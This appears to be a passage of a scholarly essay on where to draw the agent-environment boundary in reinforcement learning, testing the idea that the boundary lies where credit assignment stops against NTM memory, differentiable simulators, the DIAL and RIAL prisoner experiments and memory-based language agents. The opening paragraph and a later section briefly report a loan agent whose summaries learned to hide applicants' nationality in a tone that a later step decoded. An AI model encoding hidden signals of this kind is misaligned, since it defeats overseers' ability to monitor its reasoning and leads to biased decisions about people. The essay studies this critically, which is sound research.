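The main argument for the proposal is that training pushes everything it can adjust toward one objective. The NTM's compressed keys suited a much later lookup, and the loan agent's summaries came to hide nationality in a tone that a later step of the same agent could decode. Working toward a common end is much of what people mean by being one agent. Where credit assignment stops, training does not push the part on one side to serve the part on the other.

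Designers also draw similar boundaries. In the NTM paper's diagram, Graves and colleagues use a dashed line to separate the network from the outside world. The memory matrix is on the network's side, although their text calls the memory external. Zaremba and Sutskever draw a tighter boundary around the RL-NTM's controller, which they describe as the only part of the system that learns. They call the tapes "interfaces", a term they also use for search engines, databases and the human senses.

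In Memory-R2, Yan and colleagues treat the memory bank as external. The model chooses an operation and a fixed rule applies it to the bank, so the results of the model's past actions become part of the environment it faces from then on.

These boundaries support the proposal less than they first seem to. Gradients pass through the stored contents in both the NTM and the RL-NTM, yet the memory is inside the boundary in the NTM diagram and outside it in the RL-NTM paper. Memory-R2's bank is also outside, even though later rewards train the writes. Zaremba and Sutskever draw the boundary around the controller, whose weights are what credit changes. Credit passes through a memory on its way to those weights, but training does not adjust the stored numbers.

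### A ball that passes gradients

Some physics simulators are differentiable, which means they can compute how an object's path would change with each input. Suppose a network chooses the speed v at which to launch a ball at 45 degrees. The simulator computes the distance as v²/g, with g = 10. At v = 10, the ball lands 10 meters away, 4.4 meters short of the target at 14.4. With half the squared error as the loss, the derivative with respect to v is −4.4 · 2 = −8.8. A gradient step of size 0.1 raises the speed to 10.88, and the next ball lands at 11.8 meters.

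Suppose a launcher throws a simulated ball and the derivative passes through the ball's flight. If the agent's boundary is drawn where the derivative stops, the flight is part of the agent. If the designers replace the simulated ball with a real one, the derivative no longer passes through the flight, so the agent includes only the launcher, even though the network, the throw and the landing place can all be the same.

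Drawing the boundary where credit assignment stops works worse, because a score-function estimate can train a throw through the real ball too, and can assign credit through anything else that connects an action to a reward, such as a chess opponent or a customer's mood. All of these would then be part of the agent. Credit assignment does stop in time, at the end of an episode or a training window, but it has no comparable limit in space.

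One repair is to count only what training changes as part of the agent. The software could compute a derivative for gravity (it is +4.4 here), but nobody uses it to change g, so the ball is outside. The same reasoning puts the NTM's memory matrix outside. This removes much of the proposal's appeal, which was that it put a differentiable memory inside the agent and a text file outside.

A defender could instead count a store as inside the agent if training adjusts both what goes into it and what later uses its contents. This rule excludes a ball that the network throws once, but not a ball that it watches and hits again, because training then adjusts both the first hit and the response to where the ball went. The rule would therefore put most of a robot's surroundings inside the agent.

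### Two agents and a light switch

In *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016) compared two methods for training teams of agents that share a reward but see different things and can send each other only short, discrete messages.

Reinforced inter-agent learning (RIAL) treats a message as one more action. Each agent's network estimates the future team reward for every possible action and every possible message, and the agent usually picks the action and the message with the highest estimates. Rewards correct these estimates over time, but no derivative passes from the recipient to the sender.

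Differentiable inter-agent learning (DIAL) lets gradients pass through the communication channel between agents during training. The sender produces a real number m, the channel adds noise and squashes the result to a value between 0 and 1, and the recipient's network receives that value as an input. The recipient's error in estimating the reward therefore has a derivative with respect to m, which backpropagation carries into the sender's network. After training, the channel transmits 1 if m is above 0 and 0 otherwise.

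A small example in the paper's appendix shows why the derivative helps. The sender and the recipient each see a random bit, and the team earns 1 if the recipient's answer matches a rule that depends on both bits, and −1 if it doesn't. Until the recipient has learned to use the message, it is right half the time whatever the sender transmits, so every message earns 0 on average and RIAL's training signal doesn't favor any of them. DIAL's gradient also depends on the recipient's own bit and answer, so it does not cancel in the same way.

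The main test was a riddle about prisoners. Each day a guard takes one prisoner, chosen at random, to a room with a light switch, which is the prisoners' only way to communicate. That prisoner can announce that everyone has been in the room, which earns the team 1 if true and −1 if false. With three prisoners, RIAL and DIAL both learned to play optimally within 5,000 episodes, whether or not the prisoners shared weights, and DIAL with shared weights learned fastest. With four prisoners, DIAL with shared weights again did best, while RIAL with separate weights did no better than prisoners who could not communicate.

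In another game, two players each saw a handwritten digit and had to guess the other's digit after exchanging four single bits. DIAL learned a binary code for the digits and performed optimally, while RIAL failed to learn the game.

Under the derivative version, the DIAL prisoners are one agent and the RIAL prisoners are several. Yet both teams consist of networks that see different things and share one switch, and with three prisoners both play optimally. The DIAL team also changes from one agent to three when training ends, without any change to its weights, because the threshold passes no derivative. The credit version treats the two teams alike only by counting the RIAL prisoners as one agent too, since the team's reward also trains their messages.

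The switch is a second problem for the derivative version, which puts it inside the agent along with the simulated ball. The switch is part of the prison, but Foerster and colleagues model it as a continuous message during training, so gradients pass through it.

In a later variant, described in *An Analysis of Discretization Methods for Communication Learning with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), each agent has one network for actions and a small separate one for messages. The team reward trains the action networks, and each message network learns from the gradients of the agents that received its messages. Take two such agents, A and B, with no shared weights. Derivatives link A's message network to B's action network, and B's message network to A's action network, so under the derivative version each of these linked pairs would be one agent.

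Researchers who study learning teams often draw the agent's boundary around one member and treat the others as part of its environment. *Reinforcing the World's Edge* (Malenfant, 2026) proves that if the others keep their policies fixed during an episode, averaging over their actions turns the team's game into an ordinary single-agent problem, with the same trajectories and expected reward for every policy the agent might follow. If the others learn between episodes, the agent's environment changes even if the agent itself has stopped learning.

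### Acting without learning

Many language-model agents, like the one in *Rosetta Memory*, run on fixed weights. Some of these systems learn from results without changing the language model's weights. *MemComposer* (2026) describes two of them. MemRL keeps a utility value for each memory, and Memento trains a scorer to predict whether a past case will help.

The agent's boundary should not be drawn where credit assignment stops, because that would make the agent in MemRL a table of utility values and the language model that reads the task and acts on it part of the environment. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2023) more naturally defines an agent as a function from a history of actions and observations to probabilities for the next action. The definition does not mention training, so a fixed model or a hand-written program qualifies. The paper also notes that there is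 no real distinction between an agent and a policy.

A defender of this boundary can reply that the fixed model received credit in the past. This supports including the weights in the agent, but not the memory. Suppose a company deploys a writer that was trained on Hy-Memory's five-chunk windows and keeps one user's notes for a year. If only present credit counts, the deployed system has no agent in it. If past credit counts, a note would seem to belong to the agent for five chunks and to leave it when the sixth arrives, although neither the note nor the writer changes then.

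A stop-gradient is an even simpler case. Under the derivative version, adding this one line of code removes the memory from the agent, even though no prediction in the current run changes. The line does affect later weight updates, but it is hard to see how it could affect what the system is now.

### Control and retained data

*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, uses a different rule. It treats anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of the environment. The boundary is the limit of the agent's absolute control, not of its knowledge. A robot's motors and sensors are usually outside the agent, as are a person's muscles. The computation of reward is always outside, even when it happens in the robot's body, because it defines the task.

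This rule handles the difficult cases better. The ball's flight is outside the agent because the network controls only the throw. Another prisoner's beliefs are outside because a prisoner cannot set them. An NTM's matrix is inside because the NTM can overwrite any row, and an agent's private file of notes is inside for the same reason, whether or not training reaches the notes. A shared database that other people edit would be outside.

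Defining an agent's boundary by what the agent can change arbitrarily is circular, because we must first decide what the agent is. A fixed language model cannot alter its own weights, for instance, but nobody would count them as part of its environment.

Another approach starts from what the agent keeps. Lu, Van Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit*, define the agent state X as the data an agent maintains in order to select actions. It follows the rule

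Xₜ₊₁ = f(Xₜ, Aₜ, Oₜ₊₁, Uₜ₊₁)

where A is the action, O the observation that follows and U a random draw. The past can affect the agent's actions only through X. Lu and colleagues divide X into a summary of the current situation, knowledge about the environment, and data that the agent's own computations need, such as a random choice it made earlier.

Their example is DQN, a Q-learning network that played video games. Its knowledge consists of its weights and its replay buffer, a store of recent experience that it reuses in training. The buffer is part of the agent state even though it just holds the latest items and no gradient reaches it. Similarly, the agent in *Simple Agent, Complex Environment* (Dong, Van Roy and Zhou, 2021) counts how often it has tried each action in each situation. No reward adjusts these counts, but the agent uses them to decide how optimistic to be.

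| Case | Do derivatives pass through it? | Can the agent change it at will? | Is it agent state? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTM's memory matrix | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Private notes of a fixed language model | No | Yes | Yes |
| Ball in a differentiable simulator | Yes | No | No |
| A DIAL agent's teammate, in training | Yes | No | No |

Drawing the boundary around agent state fits common usage well, and neither a stop-gradient nor the end of training moves it. This still leaves some choice, because agent state depends on what one takes the agent to maintain. One could instead treat the agent's private notes as part of the environment, with each write as an action and each read as an observation, and predict exactly the same behavior.

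### Memory outside the agent

In *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026) study whether something outside the agent's boundary can serve as memory, without moving the boundary. They call an observation an artifact if it guarantees that some other observation came earlier. In their example, a reader who finds the corner of a page folded knows she has seen the page unfolded before.

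Their theorem states that a history containing an artifact can do without one observation. Let H be the full history and H′ the same history without the earlier observation that the artifact points to. Then the information that H gives about the next observation splits into two parts:

I(next; H) = I(next; H′) + I(next; dropped observation | H′)

The last term is 0 because H′ still contains the artifact, which determines the dropped observation. The result is modest, and its proof requires the artifact to determine both that the earlier observation occurred and when. Martin (2026), in slides for a talk with the same title, adds a condition on the steps between the two observations.

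The experiments test whether artifacts reduce the internal memory an agent needs. The agent searches a 13-by-13 grid for a goal it cannot see. Each cell shows a faint pattern of noise, and reaching the goal earns a reward of 1. The table gives the average total reward for linear Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action as a weighted sum of pixels.

| Weights per action | No path visible | Shortest path visible | Agent's own fading trail visible |
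|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 184 | 6,467 | 250 |
| 64 | 1,921 | 6,969 | 2,029 |
| 256 | 6,842 | 9,697 | 7,599 |
| 400 | 6,434 | 9,272 | 7,639 |
| 576 | 7,784 | 9,514 | 8,085 |

Agents with 16 weights that could see the shortest path earned more than three times as much reward as agents with 64 weights that could not. A randomly drawn path also helped agents of every size except the smallest, so the agents were not only following a line to the goal. But the number of weights equals the number of pixels an agent can see, so larger agents also had more visual input. The experimenters also painted the paths in advance, which makes them closer to signposts than to memory.

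The fading trail is a better test because the agent's own movements produce it. Martin and colleagues count the environment as external memory when an agent that sees an artifact does at least as well as a larger agent that doesn't. An agent with 256 weights and a trail earned 7,599, while one with 400 weights and no trail earned 6,434, a statistically significant difference. But part of that difference is luck, because the 400-weight agent happened to do worse than the 256-weight agent when no trail was visible. Between agents with 256 weights, the trail added 757, or about 1.4 standard errors, so the evidence for memory that an agent makes for itself is weak.

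Martin and colleagues also argue that these paths meet three conditions philosophers have set for external memory: it must help decisions, it must be able to change, and some process must select what is relevant. The painted paths fail the condition about change, and Martin and colleagues respond that the conditions may need refining.

If they are right, a store can work as an agent's memory without being part of the agent. This removes one motive for the proposal, since we can then explain why a notebook matters so much to an agent without moving the boundary to include it.

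### Redrawing the line around the same system

Several researchers doubt that the boundary has one correct position. *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?* (2014) notes that it is not always clear which lines of a program are the agent and which are the environment, and treats the division as a conceptual one that people draw around relatively connected and stable parts. Gupta (2024) suggests in *The Agent-Environment Boundary* that the boundary can shift as an agent gains control and understanding.

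*On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) shows that the choice of boundary can have mathematical consequences even when it changes nothing in practice. For example, programs that play video games often shrink each image before the network sees it, and one can count the shrinking as part of the agent or the environment. Many algorithms behave identically either way, but the theory about them differs.

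In Jiang's smallest example, two situations are equally likely, and the only available action earns 1 in one of them and 0 in the other. The learner can't tell them apart, so it predicts 0.5 for both. If the boundary puts this confusion inside the agent, the prediction is wrong in both situations, and a standard theorem guarantees only that the average reward is at least −0.5. If the boundary puts the confusion in the environment, the agent faces a single situation with a random reward, its prediction is correct, and the same theorem guarantees at least 0.5. The data, the algorithm and the actual average reward of 0.5 are the same in both descriptions.

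So a boundary that moves without any change in behavior is not absurd in itself, and the stop-gradient case is a weaker objection than it seemed. The problem with the proposal is that it was supposed to identify the agent by looking at training, but in MemRL, DIAL and the ball simulator it picks out something that nobody would call the agent.

### Degrees of credit

Credit also comes in degrees, so any cutoff between inside and outside the agent would be arbitrary. The gradient to an NTM's write shrinks as later writes alter the same memory row, and LaMer discounts rewards from later attempts. For memory in language-model agents, Zhang suggests building on eligibility traces, a classical technique that gives each past action a shrinking share of the credit for new rewards. If the share shrinks by a tenth at every step, a note written twenty steps ago still has about 12 percent of its initial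 share.

These degrees are a useful measure of what a channel has been trained to do. We can specify which later losses adjusted the writes, the longest delay between a write and such a loss, and the strength of the signal. For the DIAL channel, the relevant loss is the recipient's error at any later step of the episode. These details help predict whether a writer has learned to leave information for its reader, including information the designers did not want it to leave. They do not show which component chooses the actions, or what the system would lose if someone deleted the file.

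Even the size of a credit signal depends on how one measures it. Zhang wants credit-assignment benchmarks to report a reproducible contrast under a stated protocol, and does not expect them to yield a true credit value free of assumptions.

### A boundary for each training process

A defender of the proposal can accept this dependence and give up the idea of a single boundary. The agent is then defined relative to a particular training process, as the set of components that the process adjusts toward a common objective. The language model in MemRL is part of the agent relative to its pretraining, but not relative to the process that updates the utility values. The prisoners in DIAL are one learner during training and three actors afterward. Adding a stop-gradient changes the training process, so it should also change the boundary, even though it doesn't immediately change any predictions.

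Sutton and Barto offer some support for this. They write that the agent's boundary can be drawn in different places for different purposes, and that a complicated robot may contain several agents, with one agent's high-level decisions forming part of the state another faces. In an exercise about driving, they say the driver's actions could be defined as muscle twitches, pedal movements, torque on the tires or the choice of destination, and ask students whether there is any fundamental reason to prefer one.

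The relative version is coherent and informative. By its standard, the summary and the decision in the loan experiment count as one agent under ordinary reinforcement learning and as two under MONA, and the hidden signal appeared only in the ordinary case. A good place to start looking for that kind of coordination is among components that one process trained together.

Drawing the boundary where credit assignment stops defines the agent as a learner, but many questions about agents are about what acts. A current language-model agent has been through pretraining, further training on examples and reinforcement learning, and its developers may have revised its prompts after failures. Each of these processes puts the boundary in a different place. If the agent sends an email it should not have sent, a list of training processes doesn't identify what sent it.

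Credit assignment also requires a boundary to be drawn first. Reinforcement learning assigns credit to actions, and as Sutton and Barto put it, choosing the states, actions and rewards determines the line between agent and environment. Foerster and colleagues had to define flipping the switch as one prisoner's action before RIAL could train that prisoner on the team's reward.
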